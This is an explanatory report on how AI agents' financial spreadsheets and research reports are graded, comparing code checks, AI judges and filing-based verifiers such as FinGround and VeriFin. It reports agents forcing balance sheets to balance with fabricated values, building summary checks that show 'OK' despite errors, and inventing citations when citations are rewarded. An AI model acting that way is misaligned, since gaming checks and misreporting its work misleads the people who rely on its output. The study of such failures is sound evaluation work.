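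*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trap in a task from its benchmark, MBABench-2.0. The NPV function gives the company's value on 31 December 2026, but the task requires its value 201 days later. At a discount rate of 9%, the difference is almost 5% of enterprise value.

Professionals make bridge errors too. In 2016, the investment bank Lazard valued the solar company SolarCity at between $14.75 and $34.00 a share for its sale to Tesla. Fortune (2016) reported that the analysis had counted some of SolarCity's projected debt twice. According to pv magazine's *SolarCity value miscalculated by $400 million in Tesla merger*, the duplicated debt was $400m and the correct range was $18.75 to $37.75. The bottom of Lazard's range was $4.00 too low and the top $3.75 too low, but the range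 was so wide that it looked as reasonable as the correct one. Tesla's filing, quoted in *Tesla’s S-4 “Background” Disclosure* (2016), attributes the "computational error" to spreadsheets that Lazard used in its DCF.

### What code can test

A program can test a workbook in several ways, each with its own blind spot.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search for error values such as #REF! | Broken formulas | Working formulas with the wrong logic |
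| Check that assets equal liabilities plus equity | An entry made on only one side | A balance forced with an invented figure |
| Count the formulas | Results typed in as plain numbers | Formulas with the wrong logic |
| Change an input and recalculate | Results that don't respond to the input | A wrong method that responds normally |
| Compare answers to set questions with expected values | Any fault that changes an answer by more than the tolerance | Faults that leave the answers unchanged |

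Lau and colleagues describe a valuation workbook in which a script counted no formulas, so the workbook failed a criterion requiring calculated values to be formulas. Its enterprise value was $174.7bn, more than double the expected $84.5bn. It did correctly follow the mid-year convention, which treats each year's cash as arriving halfway through the year.

The balance check is meant to expose errors, but it is easy to cheat. In *FrontierFinance*, a benchmark of 25 financial modeling tasks, AI agents often passed it by inserting implausible, fabricated values to make the balance sheet balance.

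Grading code can also reject correct work. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a workbook for a leveraged buyout, a takeover financed largely with debt. One of the listed faults was typed-in values that should be formulas. The agent replaced one such value with an equivalent formula, and the grading program, which compared formulas cell by cell, failed the whole task. It had marked all 21 required changes correct, but 46 of the 4,436 cells that were supposed to stay the same didn't match. A judge whose rubric accepted equivalent formulas gave the work full marks.

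The results of recalculating a workbook can depend on the software. In one *MBABench* task, an agent's LibreOffice setup produced 1,044 #VALUE! errors in 1,782 formulas because the financial model contained a deliberate circular reference. Excel can resolve circular references by repeating the calculation until the numbers settle. A grader that recalculated workbooks with the same LibreOffice setup could fail a sound financial model.

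Checking a single valuation step can require both code and judgment. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) uses code to check the bridge from enterprise value to equity value, since a program can recompute it from net debt and the other items. It uses judgment to assess whether the analyst used the right diluted share count.

General tests cannot detect some errors. Agents on MBABench-2.0 compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. Both numbers were in the data and the subtraction was correct, but the two figures defined gross profit differently. Code can catch this error only if an expert has already worked out the right answer and written a question about it.

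An implausible assumption is even harder to catch. If the Larkmoor DCF used terminal growth of 5% instead of 3%, the value would rise to about $31 a share, and every calculation would still be correct. A rule could reject growth above some limit, but someone would have to choose the limit, and a reasonable limit for one company or currency may be wrong for another.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

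*MBABench* tests AI agents on building whole workbooks. Most of its tasks come from financial modeling competitions. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a rubric, a reference solution and the agent's workbook, all as text. Experts tested the judge by planting errors in reference solutions. In the published results, which cover seven workbooks, the judge caught 50 of 54 planted errors. It caught all 11 accuracy errors, such as wrong final results and signs, and all five cases of hardcoding, which means typing in a value instead of using a formula or a reference to an input cell.

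The judge missed both errors in anchoring, which keeps a formula's cell references fixed when the formula is copied. Suppose a formula converts a price to euros using the exchange rate in cell B1. If the reference is written as `B1` instead of `$B$1`, Excel changes it to `B2`, then `B3`, when someone copies the formula down a column. The copies then use the wrong cells, often without any visible error. Not every reference needs dollar signs, so a judge has to work out which formulas someone is likely to copy.

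In a test on real work, experts graded 24 workbooks made by three agents, using 17 criteria for each, which gave 408 verdicts. The judge agreed with 92% of them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faulty and on sound items, was 88%, and its F1 was 0.85. It was right about signs and starting values in every workbook but wrong about the final calculations in three. It also gave three wrong verdicts on hardcoding.

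In one workbook, the judge caught an error that comparing answers would have missed. The task was to calculate EBITDA for the last twelve months at the end of each quarter, which means adding up four quarters. The agent's formula was off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were so close that it still gave the expected answer. The judge failed the workbook for a logical error, noting that "the answers are coincidentally unaffected".

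The same thing could happen with Larkmoor. If it earned $60m of EBITDA in the last quarter of 2024 and in every quarter of 2025, a four-quarter sum that stopped at the third quarter of 2025 would still give the correct $240m. Code could expose the fault by changing the figure for the last quarter of 2025 to $70m. The right formula would then give $250m, while the wrong one would stay at $240m. This test requires a reference model or someone who knows the correct new answer.

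In another *MBABench* workbook, the agent had to simulate trades over more than 1,000 rows. It did the calculations elsewhere and pasted in the results. The numbers were correct, but the judge failed the workbook because it contained no calculations that anyone could check or update. Code would have caught this just as well by counting the formulas in the output columns.

### How often the judge misses a fault

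MBABench-2.0 consists of 101 new tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeler about 33 hours. Code grades 20 of its 129 criteria. One of these is the accuracy of the final calculations, on which the older judge had made three mistakes. The agent answers a set of questions in the workbook, and it fails the accuracy criterion if any number is wrong, missing or hardcoded. The code ignores differences in how numbers are displayed and accepts costs as either positive or negative, but it rejects answers in thousands where millions are required.

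A judge running on GPT-5.6 Sol grades the other 109 criteria. Poeltl and colleagues tested it on a pair of workbooks for each criterion, one clean and one with a planted violation, and ran every test three times. The judge missed 3.4% of violations and raised false alarms on 0.31% of clean examples. They then compared its verdicts with those of experts on 12 real attempts by AI agents, where it missed 11.1% of violations and raised false alarms on 1.82% of the criteria that were met. These rates imply that it missed about 24 of roughly 217 violations and raised about 17 false alarms.

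The planted violations were probably easier to find because the task authors made each one unambiguous and the judge had only one criterion to check at a time. On the real attempts, it checked an average of 96 criteria in a single conversation. The judge also receives the reference solution when it grades, and the planted examples were altered copies of that solution, so a violation could show up as a difference between two otherwise similar files. An agent's workbook may differ from the reference almost everywhere, and most of those differences are harmless.

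Poeltl and colleagues also used early runs on the planted examples to refine the judge, for instance by changing which file contents it received, so the 3.4% partly reflects how well they fitted the judge to its test. The planted test also covers every criterion equally, while agents' real violations may cluster in criteria that are hard to grade. No experiment separated these explanations. The 11.1% rate is more relevant to work by AI agents, though it comes from only 12 workbooks.

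Code could check some of the criteria that still go to the judge. One is whether the spreadsheet model keeps working under extreme but plausible inputs, such as half the revenue. The judge reads the formulas and reasons about what would happen instead of changing the inputs and recalculating, which would be easier and more reliable.

A stronger judge might miss fewer violations. When Claude Fable 5.1 regraded 303 attempts, its scores were 1.9 points lower on average, and in 60% of its disagreements with GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged a violation that GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Those attempts have no expert labels, so the extra flags could be real violations or false alarms.

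### Why the answers were wrong

Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt that failed on final calculations and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share of failed attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Repaid debt only from cash and left an available credit line unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
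| Implementation error | 11% | Modeled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product grow past 100% |

Searching for formula errors would catch some of the technical failures, but a workbook based on misread instructions can recalculate without errors. In one task, seven agents gave the balance of share capital and related accounts, $933.6m, when the question asked for the cash-flow movement, $26.4m. The balance was a real figure from the model but, like the mutual fund's "growth" field, it was not what the question asked for.

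As agents improve, general checks for broken spreadsheets will catch a smaller share of their mistakes. Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the failures among agents running on Claude and GPT models, compared with 52% among the weaker agents. Nearly all of the weaker agents' other failures came from building or delivering the workbook.

Getting every answer right doesn't guarantee a good workbook either. The task with the share capital question asks for a daily model of a company's finances over 3,653 days and includes 130 questions about it. Only Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, answered them all correctly. But it had hardcoded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially.

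### Checks that always say "OK"

Agents usually add their own checks to a workbook, with a single flag on the front page that summarizes them. In dozens of the MBABench-2.0 workbooks, the flag could show "OK" while some of the checks were broken. An attempt by Grok 4.6 used this formula:

`IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

The summary formula counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL" and reports "OK" if there are none. If a check breaks and shows #VALUE!, the formula doesn't count it. In a workbook by Claude Opus 5, the summary read "ALL CHECKS PASS" although the debt calculations contained #NAME? errors.

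Other checks work but can't fail. GPT-6 Astra set a forecast equal to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. A grader should run its own checks and test the workbook's flag. A rubric that rewards an agent for including checks should also require them to fail when someone plants an error.

### Judging with and without a detailed rubric

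*FrontierFinance* found that an AI judge's scores for financial models correlated more strongly with human grades when the judge used detailed criteria. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, either used a short guide to give a single score from 0 to 100 or went category by category through a rubric that a finance professional had written for that type of financial model. The correlation was 0.20 with the short guide and 0.63 with the rubric.

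The rubric may not explain the whole difference. Someone without financial expertise wrote the short guide, and the judge used it to grade the whole workbook at once. A good short guide, or the same guide applied one category at a time, might have done better than 0.20. The human grades also cover only ten of the 25 tasks.

Even with the rubric, the judge consistently overrated the agents' work. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0% over all 25 tasks. On the ten tasks that people graded, they gave averages of 70.9% and 61.8%. Because the sets of tasks differ, the gaps only roughly indicate how much the judge overrated the work.

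Correlation can't reveal this generosity. A judge that added 20 points to every human grade would have a correlation of 1 and still pass many workbooks that the human graders would reject. The human reviewers found that six of the ten spreadsheet models Claude Opus 4.6 built would be quicker to rebuild than to fix.

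## Checking figures against filings with code

Code can recalculate a workbook because the workbook contains the formulas. A written report gives its figures only in sentences, so a program must work out which company, period and line item each number refers to before it can check the number with simple arithmetic.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a report contains this sentence: "Larkmoor's revenue grew 16.7% to $1,200m in 2025, and its operating margin was 15.0%." A checker would go through seven steps.

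1. Split the sentence into claims that can each be right or wrong independently. Here there are three: the revenue, the growth rate and the margin.
2. Classify each claim, because the type determines the test. Code can look up revenue, but it has to recompute the growth rate and the margin.
3. Identify the company, period, line item and unit. The growth rate also depends on 2024 revenue, which the sentence doesn't mention.
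4. Fetch the filed values.
5. Recompute the derived figures from those values.
6. Compare each result with the stated number, within a tolerance. For a percentage with one decimal place, 0.05 percentage points either way covers rounding.
7. Return a verdict on each claim.

| Claim | Filed values | Correct result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $1,200m | $1,200m | $1,200m | Supported |
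| Revenue grew 16.7% | $1,200m and $1,000m | 20.0% | Contradicted |
| Operating margin was 15.0% | $180m and $1,200m | 15.0% | Supported |

A checker also needs a third verdict for claims whose inputs it can't find. Passing them by default would let invented figures through, and failing them would penalize correct figures that have no tag.

Code needs more than a company name and a year to fetch the right value. According to their documentation, the SEC's *Financial Statement Data Sets*, a free download of tagged figures, identify each number by eight fields: the filing, the tag, the tag's version, the end date, the length in quarters, the unit, any segment and any co-registrant (a related company that files jointly). For example, Larkmoor's third-quarter 10-Q would give revenue for three months and for nine months, both ending on 30 September, and only the length in quarters would distinguish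 the two figures.

### Six types of claim and 47 formulas

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that uses a similar procedure to check AI answers to questions about financial documents. The system reads values from tables in the documents instead of using XBRL, and sorts claims into six types.

| Type | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Revenue was $1,200m" | Match the value with a table cell |
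| Temporal | "Revenue fell in the third quarter" | Check the period |
| Entity-attribute | "Jane Smith is the finance chief" | Match the name with the role |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 20%" | Recompute the change |
| Regulatory | "SEC Rule 10b-5 requires this" | Look up the rule |
| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | Rebuild the formula and recompute |

For a computational claim, FinGround picks a formula from a library of 47 templates, takes the inputs from table cells and recomputes the result. It accepts the claim if the stated and recomputed numbers are within 0.5% of each other.

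Guo and colleagues tested FinGround on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which finance experts had labeled claim by claim. Computational claims were wrong more often than any other type, at 28.4%. FinGround's F1 on these claims was 90.2%. SelfCheckGPT, a general method that looks for disagreement between repeated answers, scored 71.3%. FActScore, which also splits answers into claims but checks every type in the same way, scored 58.4%.

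In an appendix, Guo and colleagues report that FinGround caught every error in 200 computational claims from the same test set, with an F1 of 98.5%. They don't explain how they chose those claims or why the score is so much higher than 90.2%, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

Sorting claims by type seems to help. Overall F1 fell from 91.4% to 87.1% with three types instead of six, while ten types gave almost no improvement over six. When Guo and colleagues removed the types, the share of unsupported claims in the final answers rose from 3.6% to 7.2% on one benchmark and from 4.9% to 11.7% on another. Removing the table search hurt most on questions that rely on tables, where that share rose from 3.8% to 10.6%.

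FinGround also rewrites the claims it rejects, so Guo and colleagues could compare its answers with those of GPT-4o using the same retrieved documents. On FinQA, a set of questions about earnings reports, FinGround made fewer unsupported claims (3.6% of its claims, compared with 11.3% of GPT-4o's), but its share of correct answers was no higher (75.1%, compared with 75.8%).

FinGround is also weak on near misses. On 50 claims with numbers within 5% of the truth, it caught only 71.4% of the errors. The errors it missed included amounts off by up to 2%, such as $1,224m for Larkmoor's revenue. A direct comparison with the correct figure of $1,200m would always catch that error. Guo and colleagues attribute many of the missed errors to the cross-encoder, a small trained model that pairs each claim with evidence before a language model gives the verdict. So arithmetic evidently doesn't decide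 all the numerical verdicts. With stricter numerical thresholds, FinGround caught 89% of the near misses, but its false alarm rate rose by 8.3 percentage points.

About half of FinGround's false alarms came from hedged language, such as "approximately", and 31% came from restated figures, where the documents contained both the old and the new value. A report that rounds Larkmoor's revenue to "roughly $1.2bn" could trigger a false alarm.

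In a four-week trial of FinGround, 24 analysts at one firm ran 1,847 queries and reported 27 errors the system had missed. More than half were computational claims whose inputs were outside the passages it had retrieved. The real number may be higher, since analysts could report only the errors they noticed.

### Binding each number to a filed fact

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, put less trust in language models. Their system checks a numerical answer against XBRL facts and can accept it, reject it or abstain.

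In VeriFin, a language model first proposes a plan that specifies the requested metric, the inputs needed, and the period, unit and formula. Code then looks for each input in the filing. The tag, period and unit must all match, and the value comes only from the filed fact. If VeriFin can't establish every input, it abstains.

The formula must also come from a source other than the answer. VeriFin looks in four places, in this order:

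- an operation stated in the question
- the filing's own calculation links, which specify how line items add up to a subtotal
- a registry of definitions
- a definition in the text of the filing

In the calculation links, Apple's total operating expenses for fiscal 2025 are the sum of research and development ($34,550m) and selling, general and administrative costs ($27,601m), or $62,151m. The sentences in a report being graded don't come with questions attached, so a grader would usually have to start from the calculation links.

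The registry contains 59 metric definitions, 17 arithmetic rules and 126 financial concepts. Its sources include CFA Institute materials and the official lists of tags. Nineteen of the definitions are specific to FinanceBench, one of the three datasets in the test, so VeriFin would probably do worse on questions its developers hadn't seen.

VeriFin passes the result to Z3, a constraint solver. This is a program that determines whether any set of values can satisfy several conditions at once. For Larkmoor's growth rate, the conditions would be:

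- Filing: 2024 revenue = $1,000m
- Filing: 2025 revenue = $1,200m
- Formula: growth = (2025 revenue − 2024 revenue) ÷ 2024 revenue
- Claim: growth is within 0.05 percentage points of 16.7%

No values satisfy all four conditions, so VeriFin rejects the claim. Because each condition has a name, the solver can list the ones that conflict, which lets a person trace the verdict back to the filing.

The list doesn't show which condition is wrong. Here it would contain all four, because dropping any one of them removes the conflict. For example, if 2024 revenue weren't fixed, a value of about $1,028m would give growth of 16.7%. VeriFin treats the filed values and the formula as correct, so it marks the claim as wrong. An ordinary program that calculated 20.0% and compared it with 16.7% would give the same verdict.

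Showing a model the conflicting values and formula may still help it correct itself. Qwen3-30B fixed 46.3% of its rejected answers on the first try after receiving these details, compared with 6.5% after a generic request to try again. The two rates come from different sets of answers, so the comparison is rough.

### No wrong answers accepted, but many right ones rejected

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six models' answers to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer that they could show to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The largest set, XBRLFiling, has 600 questions about the 10-Ks of 28 US companies.

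| Model that wrote the answers | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 0 | 92 | 7 |
| Fin-o1-8B | 436 | 49 | 0 | 107 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 0 | 231 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 50 | 0 | 460 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 73 | 0 | 482 | 10 |

An acceptance from VeriFin is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a rejection is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong when it comes from a strong model. Of the 40 GPT-5.5 answers that VeriFin rejected, 37 were right, so a grader that deducted points for every rejection would mostly penalize correct figures.

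Misreading the question can't explain all of these false alarms. VeriFin rejected 73 right answers from Qwen2.5-7B, but it accepted GPT-5.5's answers to at least 33 of the same questions. Either VeriFin's plan for a question changed between runs, or it applied a stricter standard than the one used to label the answers as right. Hall and colleagues say the two standards sometimes gave different results, but don't report how often.

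Some of the checks were themselves wrong because the solver, though it worked correctly, was given the wrong problem. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts from fiscal 2026. In another, it treated the value of property and equipment after depreciation as the value before it, and made an inappropriate adjustment for depreciation. Mixed-up sign conventions caused other false alarms.

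VeriFin's advantage over an AI judge also depended on which model wrote the answers. For Qwen3-30B, the judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 right ones, while VeriFin accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. For GPT-5.5, the judge accepted one wrong answer, and its overall accuracy was 92.7%, close to VeriFin's 93.8%.

XBRLFiling suits VeriFin well because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the same calculation links that VeriFin uses to find formulas. On the other two datasets, VeriFin gave no verdict on 20 of GPT-5.5's 67 answers and 80 of its 403. Often the values were in the filing, but VeriFin couldn't connect them to the concept in the question. VeriFin's perfect record is also less certain on these smaller samples. For two models, it accepted only ten verifiable answers from FinanceBench, so the true share of accepted answers that are right could be as low as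 69%.

### Where a language model still decides

Both systems would count as programmatic checks, but a language model interprets the text before any code runs. If the model misinterprets the text, the code will check the wrong claim and return a verdict that cites real numbers from the filings.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can drop a qualifier. Suppose a report contains the sentence "Excluding the cost of closing a factory, operating income was $195m and the margin was 16.3%." If the second claim becomes "the operating margin was 16.3%", the code will divide unadjusted operating income of $180m by revenue of $1,200m, get 15.0% and reject a correct figure.

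Choosing the right tag is hard because many tags are nearly alike. *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by having one model shortlist tags and another rank them. *FinTagging* (2025) found that accuracy in choosing the exact tag stayed low even when the list of candidates always included it. VeriFin can, for example, confuse `ProfitLoss`, which includes profit belonging to outside shareholders in subsidiaries, with `NetIncomeLoss`, which doesn't. If Larkmoor had a `ProfitLoss` of $126m and a `NetIncomeLoss` of $120m, a checker that used `ProfitLoss` by mistake would pass earnings of $1.26 a share when the correct figure is $1.20.

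The check can also use the wrong formula. FinGround prompts a language model to identify the formula that a claim implies. The formula that fits a claim of 16.7% growth uses the wrong base year, so if the model chose it, the recomputation would confirm the error. FinGround's templates reduce this risk, and VeriFin avoids it by finding the formula without using the answer.

Small error rates add up here too. If splitting the sentence, choosing the tag, choosing the period and choosing the formula each succeed 97% of the time, independently, all four will succeed only 89% of the time. It therefore helps to record which step failed. *FinAuditing* (2025), a benchmark on XBRL filings, counts errors in extracting a value separately from errors in calculating with it.

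### What the tagged data leaves out

Outside the financial statements, most of a 10-K has no tags. According to the SEC's 2026 report to Congress, the few exceptions include the cover page and cybersecurity disclosures, but not management's commentary. Companies usually give guidance, or forecasts of their own results, in that commentary or in an earnings release. Most adjusted measures appear in the same places. Code can check whether an adjusted measure adds up, but not whether the company chose the right adjustments.

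Filings don't contain market data such as the current share price of $22, the multiples of comparable companies or the revenue that analysts expected, so a checker needs another source for these figures and the date of each one.

Figures for a single division are tagged, but a program may not find them. According to the SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* page, the XBRL services that let programs request filing data directly include only facts that use standard tags and apply to the whole company. A request for the revenue of one of Larkmoor's divisions would therefore return nothing, even if the figure is in the 10-K. The SEC says the bulk download has had a field for segments since December 2024, but the download covers only the main statements. The notes, where companies usually report segment results, are in the SEC's separate *Financial Statement and Notes Data Sets*.

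Companies can also create their own tags, but only when the standard list has no suitable one, according to the rules summarized in the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024). XBRL US (2025), which supports the standard in the United States, put the average share of custom tags at 17% in 2024, down from 18% in 2023. A custom tag can be accurate, but a program needs its definition to interpret it. Because of gaps like these, Panda had to drop seven of the original 50 companies, mainly financial holding companies with non-standard tags and companies without the necessary line items.

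Restated figures cause a different problem, because the data contains two values for the same year. If Larkmoor's 2025 10-K restates 2024 revenue from $1,000m to $980m, the SEC service called "frames" returns only $980m. A checker that relied on it would reject a report that correctly quoted $1,000m from the 2024 10-K. Another SEC service returns every value a company has filed under a tag, so a program can at least detect the conflict.

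"Frames" also matches figures to the closest calendar period. If a company's fiscal 2025 ended on 31 January 2025, its revenue for that year would appear under calendar 2024, so a program that requested 2025 would get the wrong year's revenue.

Finally, companies make tagging mistakes. The SEC publishes the bulk data uncorrected and doesn't guarantee its accuracy. In a staff reminder that XBRL US (2025) republished in July, one company's filing showed a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of $78 million but tagged it as $78. The SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* (2024, since updated) has other reminders about wrong scales, negative values and dates, and about changing the tag for the same item from one year to the next. If the revenue tag changes, a program calculating growth may not find last year's revenue.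 Law firm Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks* lists choosing the wrong tag first.

If Larkmoor had tagged its revenue as $1,200 instead of $1,200m, a checker would reject every correct report. Comparing the tagged value with the number printed in the filing would expose this mistake, but not a correct number under the wrong tag.

### What code and a judge can each decide

This table assumes that the judge can open the full filing and the earnings release.

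| Claim | Example | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure in the main statements | "Revenue was $1,200m" | Code |
| Derived figure with an agreed formula | "Operating margin was 15%" | Code |
| Derived figure with competing formulas | "Payables days were 50" | Code, once the rubric specifies the formula |
| Division figure | "The largest division had revenue of $400m" | Code if it can interpret the company's tags, otherwise a judge |
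| Adjusted figure | "Adjusted operating income was $195m" | Code for the sum, a judge for the choice of adjustments |
| Restated figure | "2024 revenue was $1,000m" | Code to find both values, a judge to decide which one the report needed |
| Guidance | "Management expects revenue of $1,300m in 2026" | A judge |
| Management's explanation | "Management attributes the growth to higher prices" | A judge |
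| Actual cause | "Higher prices caused the growth" | Neither, unless the company discloses enough detail |
| Market data | "The shares trade at $22" | Code, with a dated price source |
| Forecast | "Cash flow will grow by 3% a year" | Neither, though a judge can assess the reasoning |

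## Whether the cited filing supports the figure

The faulty report gives Larkmoor's 2025 revenue correctly as $1,200m but wrongly cites the 10-K for 2024. A program that checks only the value finds the same figure and passes the report, because it never opens the cited filing.

### Four questions about one citation

A rubric often has a single line for citations, such as "claims are well sourced". That line combines four checks: whether the document exists, whether it is the right one, whether the cited passage contains the figure, and whether the passage supports the claim. A citation can pass any of the first three checks and fail the next.

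| Passes | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Document exists | The report cites an amended 10-K that Larkmoor never filed |
| Document exists | Right company, form and period | The report cites the 2024 10-K for 2025 revenue |
| Right document | Passage contains the figure | The report cites the 2025 10-K for 2025 revenue but points to the section on risks, which doesn't mention it |
| Passage contains the figure | Passage supports the claim | The report puts fourth-quarter revenue at $1,200m and cites the income statement, where $1,200m is the full-year figure |

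Code can determine whether a cited SEC filing exists, because each filing has a unique accession number that a program can look up. A language model may be a poor substitute. In *GhostCite* (2026), thirteen models with web search classified 100 academic references as valid or invalid with an average accuracy of 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

More than one filing can support the same figure. Larkmoor's 2025 10-K also gives 2024 revenue in its comparison column, so a rubric that accepted only the 2024 10-K would fail a sound citation. But a figure from the wrong period can invalidate every calculation that uses it. *FrontierFinance* therefore starts grading by screening out financial models built on improper sources or the wrong fiscal period.

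Amended filings make the second question harder, since a company can replace part of a 10-K after filing it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) studied a similar problem outside finance, giving judges a record of which documents had replaced which. With a correct record, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the record omitted a replacement, they caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone. An incomplete list of amendments could therefore be worse than no list. When the record was labeled unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges largely returned to the results they had from the texts alone, including the false alarms.

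Evaluations in other fields already separate these questions. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal reports, checks whether a cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim "rather than merely sharing the same topic". Reviewers in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) also check that each source is on an authorized list. A similar rule for financial reports would reject a news article as a source when the task calls for a filing, even if the article gives Larkmoor's revenue correctly.

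### True figures with bad citations

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes two true claims with bad citations in AI-written investment reports. One report valued Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at about $35bn and cited a press release, but the link was dead and an internet archive had no record of the page. Another report gave Amazon's share count as about 10.6 billion and cited an article that doesn't mention the number of shares.

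A grader that searches for evidence can make this problem worse, because the better it is at finding a source for the $35bn, the more likely it is to pass the claim and overlook the invented link. *CompareDR* (2026) prevents this by instructing the judge to give two verdicts, one on the citation using only the cited source and one on the fact using all the evidence. Larkmoor's 2025 revenue would correctly pass on the fact and fail on the citation.

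### What "cites sources" rewards

A report can meet the criterion "cites sources" just by including a link. Some tests that sound stricter add little. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a program accepts a link if the web server returns a success code. But *ScholarEval* (2025) found that some publishers return this code even when the address doesn't lead to the cited paper.

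A relevance test is also too weak for financial figures. The second of the three levels of checks in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tests only whether the source covers the same topic as the claim. Larkmoor's 2024 10-K would pass that test for a claim about Larkmoor's revenue even if the figure were wrong. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents outside finance, uses a citation prompt that accepts a passage if it supports "some key points" of the sentence. Under that standard, the income statement's $1,200m could be enough to pass the sentence "Revenue rose 25% to $1,200m", although the growth rate is wrong.

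Rewarding links could encourage models to invent them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication among models with post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Models without post-training showed no such rise overall. Naboulsi then trained a scorer only on surface features of citations, not on whether the sources existed. It gave the post-trained models' answers higher scores 86% of the time, and further analysis showed that it was rewarding the number of citations. Naboulsi doesn't claim that reward caused the fabrication, since no experiment changed the reward. The models may have been following the instruction to cite.

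### Genuine quotes, wrong answers

A stricter grader can require an exact quote that contains the figure. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested how much such a quote proves, using 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings by 45 US companies. Ten small open models each received three pages per question and had to return a value, its scale, a page number and a quote, or answer "not found". Code then checked that the page was one of the three, that the quote appeared on it word for word, and that the quote contained the value.

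Across the ten models, 6,310 answers passed every check, and 1,017 of them (16%) were wrong. In 73 of these cases, the requested figure wasn't on any of the pages. Nandula sorted the other 944 by cause:

- Wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions: 57%
- Another period or column on the right line: 30%
- Wrong item: 13%

One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. The best model quoted the correct line, which contains four numbers, but answered −2,874 (in millions) instead of 3,145. The quote was genuine and included both figures, but the model took its answer from the wrong column.

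Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the check would still miss them. Nandula suggests also requiring the model to quote the column header and the statement of units. Giving a model a second try after a failed check is riskier. It raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and significantly increased that number for four models. A model can satisfy the check by finding a line that contains its wrong value.

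Comparing the answers with filed values would catch most of these errors, because the values are wrong. Using both checks therefore covers a wrong value with a genuine quote and a correct value with a bad citation. It still misses a sentence such as "Higher prices raised revenue to $1,200m" that cites the income statement. The figure and the document are right, but an income statement doesn't explain why revenue rose. In automated grading, the judge has to read the claim and the passage together to catch this.

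### How well judges assess support

*FinLFQA* provides some evidence on how well an AI judge can check whether filings support an answer's claims. The judge, GPT-4o, received the filings, the question, a reference answer and a model's answer. It scored the model's answer from 1 to 5 on each of accuracy, numerical correctness and support from the filings. Two annotators with finance backgrounds scored 50 random examples in the same way. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.807 for numerical correctness but only 0.630 for support.

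This gap fits the idea that checking a number is easier than checking what a passage supports, but 50 examples are too few to measure the difference well. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 0.68 to 0.89 for numerical correctness and 0.43 to 0.77 for support. The annotators may also have disagreed more about support, which would lower the correlation for any judge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current judge could do considerably better.

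FinLFQA also checks citations without a judge. Each clause of an answer cites numbered paragraphs, and code compares them with the paragraphs that experts chose. If the experts chose paragraphs 4 and 9 and the answer cites 4, 9 and 12, it includes all the evidence, but a third of its citations count as wrong. This check takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it penalizes a good citation if the experts didn't list the cited paragraph, even when that paragraph contains the same figure.

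Evidence from outside finance also suggests that support is hard to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model who evaluated the same claims and citations agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, and 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported the claim. Agreement rose to 81% and 75% without one system whose claims were hard to interpret, so clearer claims may help as much as a better judge.

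### Good reports with unsupported claims

Haque and colleagues compared investment reports by four AI research agents with reports by professional analysts. They measured quantitative accuracy by comparing forecasts with companies' actual results, and target prices and recommendations with share prices three and six months later. The forecast error is the difference between the forecast and the result, divided by the average of the two. If a report forecast revenue of $1,300m for Larkmoor and the result was $1,250m, the error would be $50m ÷ $1,275m, or 3.9%.

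To measure verifiability, GPT-5 split each report into claims, and GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the page it cited. If the program couldn't extract the page, GPT-4o searched for the source. Haque and colleagues call this measure objective because the cited page serves as ground truth. But language models still decide whether the page supports the claim, and the comparison with human graders didn't cover those decisions.

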